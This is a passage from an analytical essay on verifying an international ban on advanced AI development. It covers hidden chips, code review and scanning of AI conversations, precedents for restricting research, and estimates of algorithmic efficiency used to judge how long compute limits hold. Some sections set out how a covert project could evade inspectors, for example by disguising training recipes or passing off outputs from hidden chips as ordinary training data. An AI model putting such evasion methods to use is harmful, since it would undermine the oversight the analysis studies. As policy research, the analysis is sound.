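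| Hidden H100s | Time for a run of 10^24 FLOP | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A team with 100 hidden chips would lose most of a year, and one with 1,000 would lose a month. Under MIRI's draft, the team with 1,000 would have little reason to risk using a monitored site, since it could carry out the largest legal run on its own chips. The review would be more valuable under a looser agreement, such as one that allowed runs of 10^26 FLOP at monitored sites, because a thousand hidden chips would be a poor substitute for those sites.

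The review could miss methods that never leave hidden chips, and also some improvements used on monitored chips. A better training recipe may consist of familiar methods with different settings, such as how quickly to adjust the weights at each stage, and might appear in the code as only a short list of numbers. A covert team could also use a new method to train a model on hidden chips, have that model write solutions to thousands of mathematics problems, and pass the solutions to a company as ordinary training data. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data went into a model, but Scher thinks these methods need more work before inspectors can rely on them.

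The fourth premise is weakest here. Reviewing code on a monitored cluster is a check on what the chips are doing, and a violator can't avoid it by keeping the research secret. But Scher cites no direct precedent for such reviews, and nobody knows how often a reviewer would recognise a deliberately disguised method.

Monitored chips could also be used for banned research by running AI systems that propose ideas and write code for experiments. Inspectors could require software that scans users' questions and the systems' answers. Many AI companies already scan for prohibited uses, such as help with biological weapons. Adding AI research to these scans would be fairly easy, but proving to a foreign inspector that they cover every conversation would be hard. A user might also disguise the work as something harmless. Because a model needs relatively few chips to answer questions, Scher thinks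 scanning would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

A stricter rule would let chips run only approved models. The closest precedent is the copy-protection software that film and music companies use, which has a poor record. Inspectors would also need to know that an approved model could not do the banned research, and no current test can establish that.

### Keeping methods and models from spreading

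Scher's remaining measures are meant to keep dangerous knowledge from reaching a covert project. Laboratories could stop publishing their methods and protect their unpublished ones from theft. A project that could not steal them would have to start from public research, which he estimates is perhaps several months behind the leading companies. This would delay the project once, but it would provide no continuing evidence that the project had not advanced since.

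Governments could also restrict the spread of AI models that can do AI research. Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of research skill. A low score is weak evidence, because further training might bring out an ability that the test missed. These limits would also come late, since the leading companies already use their models for much of their research. The companies could keep the weights of those models secret, but Scher doubts that their security would stop a state determined to steal them.

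Controlling software in this way has a precedent. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, added programs for breaking into computers to their control list. Critics doubt that such controls would hold for AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that the core techniques are well known, that rival states can match the leading models within months, and that any attempt to stop AI from spreading would constantly erode.

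### How earlier restrictions on knowledge fared

The most successful example of a limit on research comes from nuclear physics, and it began without a law. In 1940 physicists in the United States, led by Leo Szilard, started to withhold results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One withheld paper showed that graphite absorbs few neutrons and would therefore work well in a reactor. German scientists measured this wrongly, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. Mark and Scher (2025) use this history in *Governing AI R&D* to show what scientific secrecy can achieve. The success also depended on luck, because a more careful German measurement would have made the secrecy pointless.

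The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. The rule has lasted partly because officials can recognise much of the dangerous information, such as the amount of plutonium a bomb needs. Secrecy also did not have to be perfect, because someone who learns the design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large and conspicuous facilities to produce. The restrictions slowed the spread of the knowledge but did not stop it, and nine states now have nuclear weapons.

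It is still uncertain whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government later dropped the case as moot, and the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

Patent law has provided a quieter form of control. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, American agencies can have a patent application withheld and forbid the inventor to reveal the invention. At the end of the 2024 financial year, 6,471 such orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*; 356 of them were new that year, nearly three times as many as the year before. Most orders concern inventions developed with government involvement (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), so many of the inventors have little reason to object.

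The system also has an administrative advantage that an AI research ban would lack, because inventors who want a patent submit their ideas to the government themselves. A researcher can put a new training method online without asking anyone's permission, and a company that keeps the method as a trade secret files no application.

Private inventors received 53 secrecy orders in the 2007 financial year, and by then nobody had successfully challenged one in court, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly* (2007). The government has not released its criteria for issuing the orders, the Federation notes, so outsiders cannot tell how much harmless work the orders suppress.

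The history of limits on cryptography is discouraging. Until 1996, American export rules treated encryption software as a munition, so software companies that wanted to sell abroad offered weaker encryption. But academics had been publishing strong methods since the 1970s, and by the 1990s banks and online shops needed them. Campaigners printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government, and in 1996 a federal district court agreed that his code was a form of speech. Mark and Scher note that the case set no binding precedent. Even so, the government had abandoned most of the controls by 2000.

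AI algorithms have more in common with encryption than with bomb designs. They are short and commercially valuable, and thousands of people outside government understand them. But anyone with an ordinary computer could use a new encryption method at once, while the most capable AI models still need large numbers of chips, which helps inspectors. As long as they do, monitored chips can partly serve the purpose that enriched uranium served in nuclear secrecy. Further improvements in algorithms would gradually remove this advantage.

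### Wrongful suspicion, surveillance and repression

Any method of screening people will sometimes flag innocent ones. Suppose inspectors screen 30,000 researchers, 30 of whom are breaking the ban, with a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest people. About 300 innocent researchers would come under suspicion. If the test caught 30% of the violators, only nine of the roughly 309 people flagged would be guilty. A test that caught 90% would find 27 violators, but it would still flag the same 300 innocent people. Annual screening would produce a new list every year. Further investigation could lead to a lost job or a refused visa, even for someone who was later cleared.

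Deliberate abuse is a greater worry, because a government that is allowed to read researchers' messages, follow their careers and search their homes could use the same powers against political opponents. Scher himself warns of repression, excessive surveillance, leaks of secrets and the suppression of legitimate research. A ban on publishing methods could also make AI less safe in one respect, because independent experts need to know how a model was built to judge its developer's safety claims.

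Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If development continues, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control superintelligence, and those people could hold on to power permanently. They also note that the American government already inspects nuclear plants, restricts nuclear publications and conducts extensive surveillance. They would limit abuse through narrow powers, transparency and control by several states. Their comparison with continued development will persuade readers who believe superintelligence is close and would concentrate power like this, but it gives others little reason to accept new monitoring. Existing surveillance powers are also a weak argument for adding more.

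*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a different reply, that a ban adopted now would not need to be very invasive because the most advanced AI still requires an extraordinary number of chips. If dangerous development became possible on a laptop, enforcement would have to reach much further into private life. This is a good argument for acting early if governments are going to act at all, but it is less comforting to AI researchers, because Article IX would have officials monitor their employment from the start.

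Checks can be designed to reduce the harm. With automated review, people need to read code and messages only when the software finds a likely violation, and whistleblower channels require almost no surveillance. Scher considers these channels among the measures least open to abuse and, along with interviews and signed statements, among the easiest to introduce. Many checks on chip use, by contrast, still need years of technical work. The least invasive checks could therefore come first, although they would not be enough against a well-organised state.

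American courts would also limit what the government could do. According to Mark and Scher, the constitutional right to free speech probably protects algorithms, though not model weights. They expect judges to treat the classification of AI research as a "classic prior restraint", an order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders unconstitutional unless the government shows that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A paper that makes training 6% cheaper would probably not pose such a threat by itself. An American court might therefore strike down a measure that the treaty required, and China could then accuse the United States of breaking the agreement.

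### How many researchers would stop

A ban can reduce even research that inspectors cannot see, because researchers would fear prison and the disapproval of colleagues. Scher speculates that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but this depends on whether people believe the government will enforce the law.

*Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more optimistic estimate. It accepts that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, but suggests that a ban on publishing new ones would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. Among 30,000 researchers, that would leave 30 violators. For the same group, Scher's range is equivalent to 300 to 3,000 people still working full time. The two guesses measure slightly different things and neither is based on data, but they imply very different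 amounts of work for the police.

There is good reason to expect that a ban would reduce research somewhat even if evasion is easy. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* observes that researchers generally want to have publishable ideas and to do work that their society regards as good or at least neutral. A secret project can offer neither publication nor public respect. It can still offer money and appeal to patriotism, though, and a ban would leave many specialists looking for work. Governments faced a similar danger with Soviet nuclear scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 they set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep those scientists in peaceful jobs. Scher and colleagues cite the center as a model for giving AI researchers incentives as well as penalties.

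Deterrence will probably work best on companies and academics, who have careers and reputations to protect, and least on a state's own covert project. The threat of prison does not deter AI systems that do research, so as they do more of it, the number of people who stopped would become a worse measure of how much research continued.

Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. He regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, because they could run both experiments and the AI systems that design them. Two of his strongest measures, reviewing training and scanning AI conversations, work only on chips that inspectors have already found, so every chip they miss weakens the limit on research as well as the limit on compute.

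## How much more existing chips can do as algorithms improve

A chip that inspectors miss becomes more useful as algorithms improve. The argument's fifth premise depends on how fast this happens, and published estimates vary widely. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The table shows how much effective compute they would provide in a year after algorithms had improved for five years at three different rates.

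| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain after five years | Effective compute of 16 H100s in one year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 10 times | 2 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 5 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 100,000 times | 2 × 10^28 |

Each of these rates has some support. At the highest rate, two servers could do the work of a training run about 200 times larger than 10^26 FLOP. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason to ask what the rates measure.

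### Comparing models from different years

The simplest method is to pick a test score, find models that reached it at different times, and compare the compute used to train them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* for a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The least training compute used to reach that score fell 50-fold in roughly two years among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included, so a few unusual models can change the result enormously. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a more extreme example. OpenAI's GPT-5 performed similarly to xAI's Grok 4, which was released about a month earlier, but used about a fifth of the training compute. If a fivefold reduction happened every month, the compute needed would fall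 by a factor of about 240 million in a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided relying on a few pairs by fitting one formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by a model's error in predicting the next word of a text. The error falls as developers add parameters (N) and training text (D):

error = a / (N_eff)^α + b / (D_eff)^β

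N_eff and D_eff are the actual N and D multiplied by efficiency factors that grow at a constant rate each year. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so A, algorithmic efficiency, grows as the product of the two factors. The compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, so A grew about 2.7 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times. The common figure of three times a year comes from this estimate. The range of two to six in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also comes from a 2024 study and matches this interval, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

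The contribution of better algorithms is hard to measure mainly because compute has increased as algorithms have improved. If a laboratory uses ten times more compute for its next model and also changes its training method, no one can tell from the model's performance how much each change contributed. Comparing hundreds of models helps only if some combine old methods with a lot of compute, or new methods with little, and developers rarely pay to train such models.

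Developers also choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias the result in either direction. The formula understates algorithmic progress if the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, because it attributes some of their success to data. It overstates progress if good methods let laboratories get by with less data. Experiments that hold the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. On a first pass, Whitfill concludes that Ho and colleagues may have overstated the growth rate about ninefold, which would reduce their estimate from a factor of 2.7 a year to a gain of about 12% a year. But the experiments differ from the historical data in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the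 gap in β to the size of the models in their data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two inputs by using families of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks of varying difficulty. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

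Within a model family, b stays the same, so comparing its members gives k, the benefit of extra compute. k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for the same capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6), with estimates ranging from 1 to 50.

The estimated gain was about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40, when the trend instead followed the models with the highest b, which got the most out of their compute. This may be the more relevant figure for a covert project, which would want the most efficient method available. But k comes from only 12 models by one company. The Llama 3.1 family implies gains of 20- to 30-fold a year, and the two older families imply gains of four- to eightfold.

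Mertens and colleagues compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and separated progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first and last of three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5 times a year. This is a loose average, because in the regression the whole gain came between the first and second periods, with none after that.

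| Estimate | Published | What it compares | Yearly gain (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2024 | Error in predicting text | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2025 | Length of tasks a model can complete | 3.5 (2–37) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6 (1–50) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most efficient models | 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 9 (3–40) |
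| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 2026 | MMLU-Pro | about 3.5 |

Newer reviews have not narrowed the range. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. Anson Ho, who led two of the studies in the table and wrote Epoch AI's review, guesses about ten times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 3.2-fold annual fall in the cost of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That figure is for inference, so it does not confirm the similar estimate of three times a year for training.

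Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an improvement. Measures of text prediction capture only one ability, while benchmark scores also reflect post-training and data chosen to suit the test. Efficiency gains can also be counted twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of a company that buys more chips and finds that they now run at 40% of their maximum speed instead of 60%, until its engineers restore the 60%. Counting the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while also counting all the new chips at 60%, would include the same improvement twice.

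### Gains that depend on scale

DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2. If algorithms had become ten times more efficient each year, the total gain would be about a millionfold, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Better training data may be one explanation. Another may be that some methods gain a larger advantage as compute grows, which makes a single discovery look like years of steady progress.

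Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the second explanation by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies over about a decade. They trained small Transformers with one modern component at a time removed or replaced, and measured how much extra compute each altered model needed. Most components saved less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes, including the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7, so combining individually measured gains can exaggerate progress. Including generous estimates from other papers for untested changes raised the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

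They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Above a minimum that no model can avoid, the error fell with training compute, C, as follows:

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. To match the Transformer's error, the LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies this factor by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. By contrast, a Transformer without the main design changes made since 2017 improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one.

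Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360 times since 2012 by extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. The change from the LSTM to an early Transformer contributes a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributes 3.7. Developers adopted this balance after DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla. Everything else contributes 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the total are calculated from logarithms. The change to the Transformer accounts for 72%, and it and the better balance, which both depend on scale, together account for 88%.

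The total corresponds to 2.1 times a year, not far below the usual estimate, but it depends on the baseline. Transformers that receive more compute every year appear to become 63% more efficient annually when compared with the LSTM, even if nobody improves them, but they show no yearly progress when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

The estimates are highly uncertain. The experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips, and the LSTM runs stayed below about 10^17 FLOP, so the headline result extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, and a less careful way of varying it gives a range of 17 to more than two million. Even so, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in these tests. The study leaves out nearly everything since 2023, including the reasoning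 models that now lead the field.

A separate experiment supports the idea that progress is slower at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training recipes and public text datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, or about seven hours on one H100. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Used together, they reduced it by a factor of about 1.6 per year. The experiment used easy, mostly multiple-choice tests and left out synthetic data and post-training.

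These results fit Josephson's distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent advances. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the full study behind Josephson's article, found that every compute-dependent advance it examined changes the model's attention mechanism, but it is unclear why only some advances depend on scale.

### What a hidden cluster would gain

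A yearly rate measured on the leading models may overstate the gain for a hidden cluster, because those models receive more compute every year and the cluster may not. Suppose the leading models improve threefold a year, and a factor of 1.63 of that comes from using Transformers at ever larger scale. A cluster that stays the same size would improve by a factor of only 3 / 1.63, or about 1.8, a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reaches a similar figure from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the compute needed for a given result halves about every 13 months, which is a gain of 1.9 times a year. Most of that gain still comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer, which a covert project has already made.

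But a hidden cluster is small only compared with today's largest data centres. One H100 performs 10^16 FLOP, roughly the scale of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, in 25 seconds. A project with enough leftover chips for 10^24 FLOP has nearly 80 times the compute they extrapolated to. It can already benefit greatly from the Transformer and the Chinchilla balance. It would miss methods that start to help only in runs of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, and nobody has measured how much of current progress comes from such methods.

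Some improvements may favour smaller users. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters most for small models, which have less capacity to waste on bad text. Volunteers working on cheap models have already made large gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent program that matches it on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks for $73. The essay's author, who has no experience of training language models, guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six in the 600-fold saving, and better data for a factor of eight. Excluding hardware, the cost fell about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. A covert project could download much of that better data before a treaty took effect.

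Developers also differ in skill. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some get up to 61 times as much from a given amount of compute as others, with the largest differences among smaller models. Within the major companies, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. At a threefold improvement per year, the rest of the field would need more than three years to make up a 41-fold difference. A covert project that recruited the right people or stole the right methods might gain as much as it would from several years of published research.

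Part of these differences probably comes from distillation, or training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Estimates of efficiency usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation would help a covert project reproduce what existing models can do, but it could not supply a dangerous capability that no model yet has. If a treaty stops everyone from building a larger model with that capability, the project has no output to train on.

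A two- to threefold gain per year therefore seems a reasonable central estimate for pre-training on a cluster of fixed size, though the small-scale experiments suggest less. The gain could be tenfold per year if post-training and distillation are included. Nearly all the data predate the recent acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, and they reflect conditions in which research was legal and compute was growing. Under a treaty, automated research could raise the rate, while a shortage of chips for experiments would lower it.

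### Who gains when the largest users are capped

Better algorithms help developers whether they have little compute or a lot. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more people can afford to train a model with a given capability, from a performance effect, where everyone can get more from the compute they already have. Because of the performance effect, those with the most compute tend to reach new capabilities first.

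Suppose algorithms become ten times more efficient. The table shows the effective compute of three developers, first without a limit and then with lawful training runs capped at 10^24 FLOP.

| Developer | Physical compute (FLOP) | Effective compute without a cap | Effective compute with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest company | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Smaller company | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
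| Covert project | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

Without a cap, the covert project can do what previously took 10^25 FLOP, but the largest company is still a hundred times ahead. That lead has some value for safety, because if a new capability proves dangerous, the company will probably discover it first, and governments will have time to prepare defences before others catch up.

Under a cap, the access effect still applies in full. The performance effect also still applies, but it no longer favours the companies that inspectors can watch. A covert project that had hidden enough chips for 10^25 FLOP could train with ten times as much computing power as any lawful developer, and would probably reach new capabilities first. Other governments might then learn of a dangerous capability only when the project used it. They would still have the models trained before the treaty and, if the treaty let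 them keep their chips, far more computing power to run them on. Whether that would be an adequate defence depends on the capability.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the leading models to their training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier in their data. Better methods mattered much more for small models that matched older, larger ones. A cap on training compute would therefore remove the main source of progress in the leading models, but capabilities could still spread to smaller models, mainly through better methods.

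Forethought points out that if most algorithmic improvements need more compute to be worth much, a firm cap on training runs would limit AI progress more than the usual threefold rate suggests, and a research ban would be less necessary. If governments instead let training runs grow and tried only to suppress new algorithms, the best methods would become easy to notice, since even a badly built Transformer might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100. This reasoning assumes that future improvements will resemble past ones, and Forethought acknowledges that the evidence for post-training is only suggestive.

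### Sudden jumps and gains outside training

An average rate is a poor guide if progress comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone contributed as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues find that a few large changes account for most of the gain, separated by long periods of minor refinement. A treaty that lowered its thresholds by a factor of three each year would keep up with steady progress at that rate. If someone published a tenfold improvement the day after a revision, the thresholds would be too high by a factor of ten until governments agreed on new ones.

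The arrival of reasoning models, which OpenAI began to release in 2024, may have been such a jump. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early ones matched older models trained with about ten times the compute on certain science and mathematics tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capabilities of leading models began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, several months before those releases. Their method is not reliable enough to confirm this acceleration, because in simulated data with no acceleration it reported one 38% of the time on average.

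A limit on training compute also misses much of what developers do after pre-training. Epoch AI cites estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, at least on the tasks it suits. A threshold can include the operations used in post-training, but a small number of operations may add a lot of capability. Other gains require no training, such as those from giving a model a search engine or letting it write a program and correct the errors.

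Developers can also partly replace training compute with compute used while the model runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more compute to train it. If the trade works at the same rate in reverse, a project could train with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute and make up the difference by using ten times more compute on each answer. That would be impractical for a company with millions of customers, but a covert project might need only a few thousand answers.

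## How long a limit on compute can hold

A limit on compute expires when better algorithms make the leftover chips sufficient for a dangerous training run. How long that takes depends on how far short the chips fall at the start and how quickly algorithms make up the difference. Let R be the compute that a dangerous model needs with the algorithms available when the limit begins. L is the compute that a covert project gets from its leftover chips in a year, and g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. After t years, a year's work on the same chips has an effective compute of L × g^t. The limit expires when

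L × g^t = R

and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(R/L) / ln(g)

Nobody knows R, but suppose it is 10^27 FLOP, ten times the 10^26 FLOP that the largest training runs have probably passed. One H100 supplies about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so 1,000 hidden H100s supply an L of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, and R/L is about 79. If efficiency triples each year, the limit holds for ln(79)/ln(3), or about four years. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of chips and for rates of efficiency growth that cover most of the published range.

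| Leftover H100-equivalents | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 11 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 500,000 | No time | No time | No time |

A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about two months, even with no algorithmic progress. A limit on compute therefore offers no protection against a project of that size training such a model.

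Because the time gained depends on the logarithm of the reduction in chips, finding hidden chips delays smaller projects less than one might expect. If efficiency triples each year, inspectors who find 90% of the leftover chips gain 2.1 years, whether the project began with 10,000 chips or 100. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, finding the same share gains 5.7 years, so finding chips and slowing research reinforce each other.

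The formula leaves out the time the training run takes. A project that can't change its methods during a run must weigh starting early with worse algorithms against leaving its chips idle while algorithms improve. It finishes soonest with a run of 1/ln(g) years, which is 11 months at g = 3 and two and a half years at g = 1.5. Including the run adds three months to a year to the durations for 1,000 chips.

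### An unknown danger level and uneven progress

The estimate of how long a limit can hold depends heavily on the assumed value of R. At g = 3, each tenfold increase in R adds 2.1 years. A thousand hidden H100s would take about two years to reach a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP, and about eight to reach one that needs 10^29 FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and give this as a reason to set their thresholds low. The uncertainty also makes it hard for a government to know when a limit has stopped working, because it may learn the value of R only after someone has trained a model with the capability.

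Progress is also uneven. Josephson quotes Amodei as saying that leading companies frequently find ways to save compute by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes by a factor of 2, and once in a while by a factor of 10. At a usual pace of threefold a year, those discoveries equal two months, seven and a half months and 2.1 years of progress. The average already includes them, so they don't shorten the expected duration of a limit. But a tenfold discovery could suddenly take away half the time from a limit that officials expected to last four years. Scher and colleagues worry about such jumps mainly because they might come with little warning, whereas steady progress would give governments many signs that an agreement was weakening.

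### Thresholds that have to keep falling

Governments could try to keep a limit from expiring by tightening it as algorithms improve. A training-compute threshold has to fall by a factor of g each year to guard against the same capability. At g = 3, the thresholds in MIRI's draft would change as follows.

| Years after the agreement | Ban on training runs above (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100s) |
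|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 4.2 | 10^22 | 0.16 |

After about two and a half years, a single H100 would have too much computing power to leave unmonitored. After 4.2 years, the ban would apply to runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, the level below which the draft originally required neither approval nor monitoring. One H100 can complete a run of that size in nine and a half months.

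If governments left the ban at 10^24 FLOP instead, after 4.2 years a lawful training run could achieve what originally took 10^26 FLOP. The treaty would then permit models as capable as those it was meant to rule out. This would take 7.8 years if algorithmic efficiency grew 1.8-fold a year, which may be closer to the truth for clusters of fixed size, and 2.1 years if it grew 9-fold a year.

Lower thresholds are harder both to agree on and to enforce. Inspectors can visit every site with thousands of chips, but a limit below one H100 would cover ordinary workstations and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think trying would be morally wrong. This is their main reason for also restricting research.

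### How restricting research lengthens the limit

A research ban makes the limit last longer by lowering g. The duration is inversely proportional to ln(g), so doubling the duration requires halving ln(g), which means lowering g from 3 to about 1.7.

Halving research effort probably would not achieve this. Laboratories that have to cut back can drop their least promising projects first. Rival companies often pursue the same idea, so losing one team may not slow overall progress at all. And ten researchers working in parallel rarely achieve as much as one researcher working ten times as fast, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. The table compares progress that falls in proportion to effort with progress that falls only with its square root, for a project with 1,000 hidden H100s and a growth rate of 3 before the ban.

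| Research effort that remains | Duration if progress falls in proportion | Duration if progress falls with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 years | 4 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 5.6 years |
| 10% | 40 years | 13 years |
| 1% | 400 years | 40 years |

The square root is only an illustration, and nobody can forecast a technology 400 years ahead. Still, if a ban cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, as Scher guesses, the limit would last more than a decade in every case. A ban that only halved effort would add 1.5 to 4 years. Most of the benefit comes from deep cuts, which also require the most intrusive enforcement.

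The relevant g is the rate at which the covert project's methods improve, whether the improvements come from its own research or from others. If one country stays outside the agreement and its universities keep publishing, the project can use their results. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would in any case hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

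Automation could instead raise g. If algorithms improved twice as fast as the threefold rate implies, g would be 9, and 1,000 hidden H100s would be enough after two years. If they improved three times as fast, g would be 27 and the limit would hold for 16 months. Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems able to automate much of AI development could find efficient algorithms quickly enough to compensate for restrictions on hardware. They therefore want governments to stop before anyone trains such systems, which is getting harder as companies hand over more of their research to AI.

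### How many chips would remain

All these durations depend on L, the leftover compute. Hidden data-centre chips are probably the most dangerous part of L, because they work best together.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the scenario's forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by identifying large data centres and following manufacturers' customer records.

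The other 1.5% would still be a great deal of compute. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so 1.5% is three million, though they would not all belong to one government. For a competent Chinese project that began diverting chips a year before the deal, the group's median estimate is about 0.5% of the world's compute, or a million H100-equivalents, with an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4%, or 200,000 to 2.8 million. A million could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. The group considers an American project of similar size about as feasible but has studied it less closely.

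Smuggling shows roughly how much compute a determined buyer can already obtain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, which supports the low end of the range.

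A treaty might lead China to declare many of these chips. But if China declared only half of the median estimate, the remaining 330,000 chips could complete the run in about three months.

Small clusters add a different kind of uncertainty. Under MIRI's draft, 63 clusters of 16 H100s each could all be lawful and unmonitored. Together they would contain about 1,000 chips and cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. They could not easily train one large model together today, but if research on distributed training succeeded, L would grow without anyone hiding or buying a chip.

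### Why a covert project may need longer

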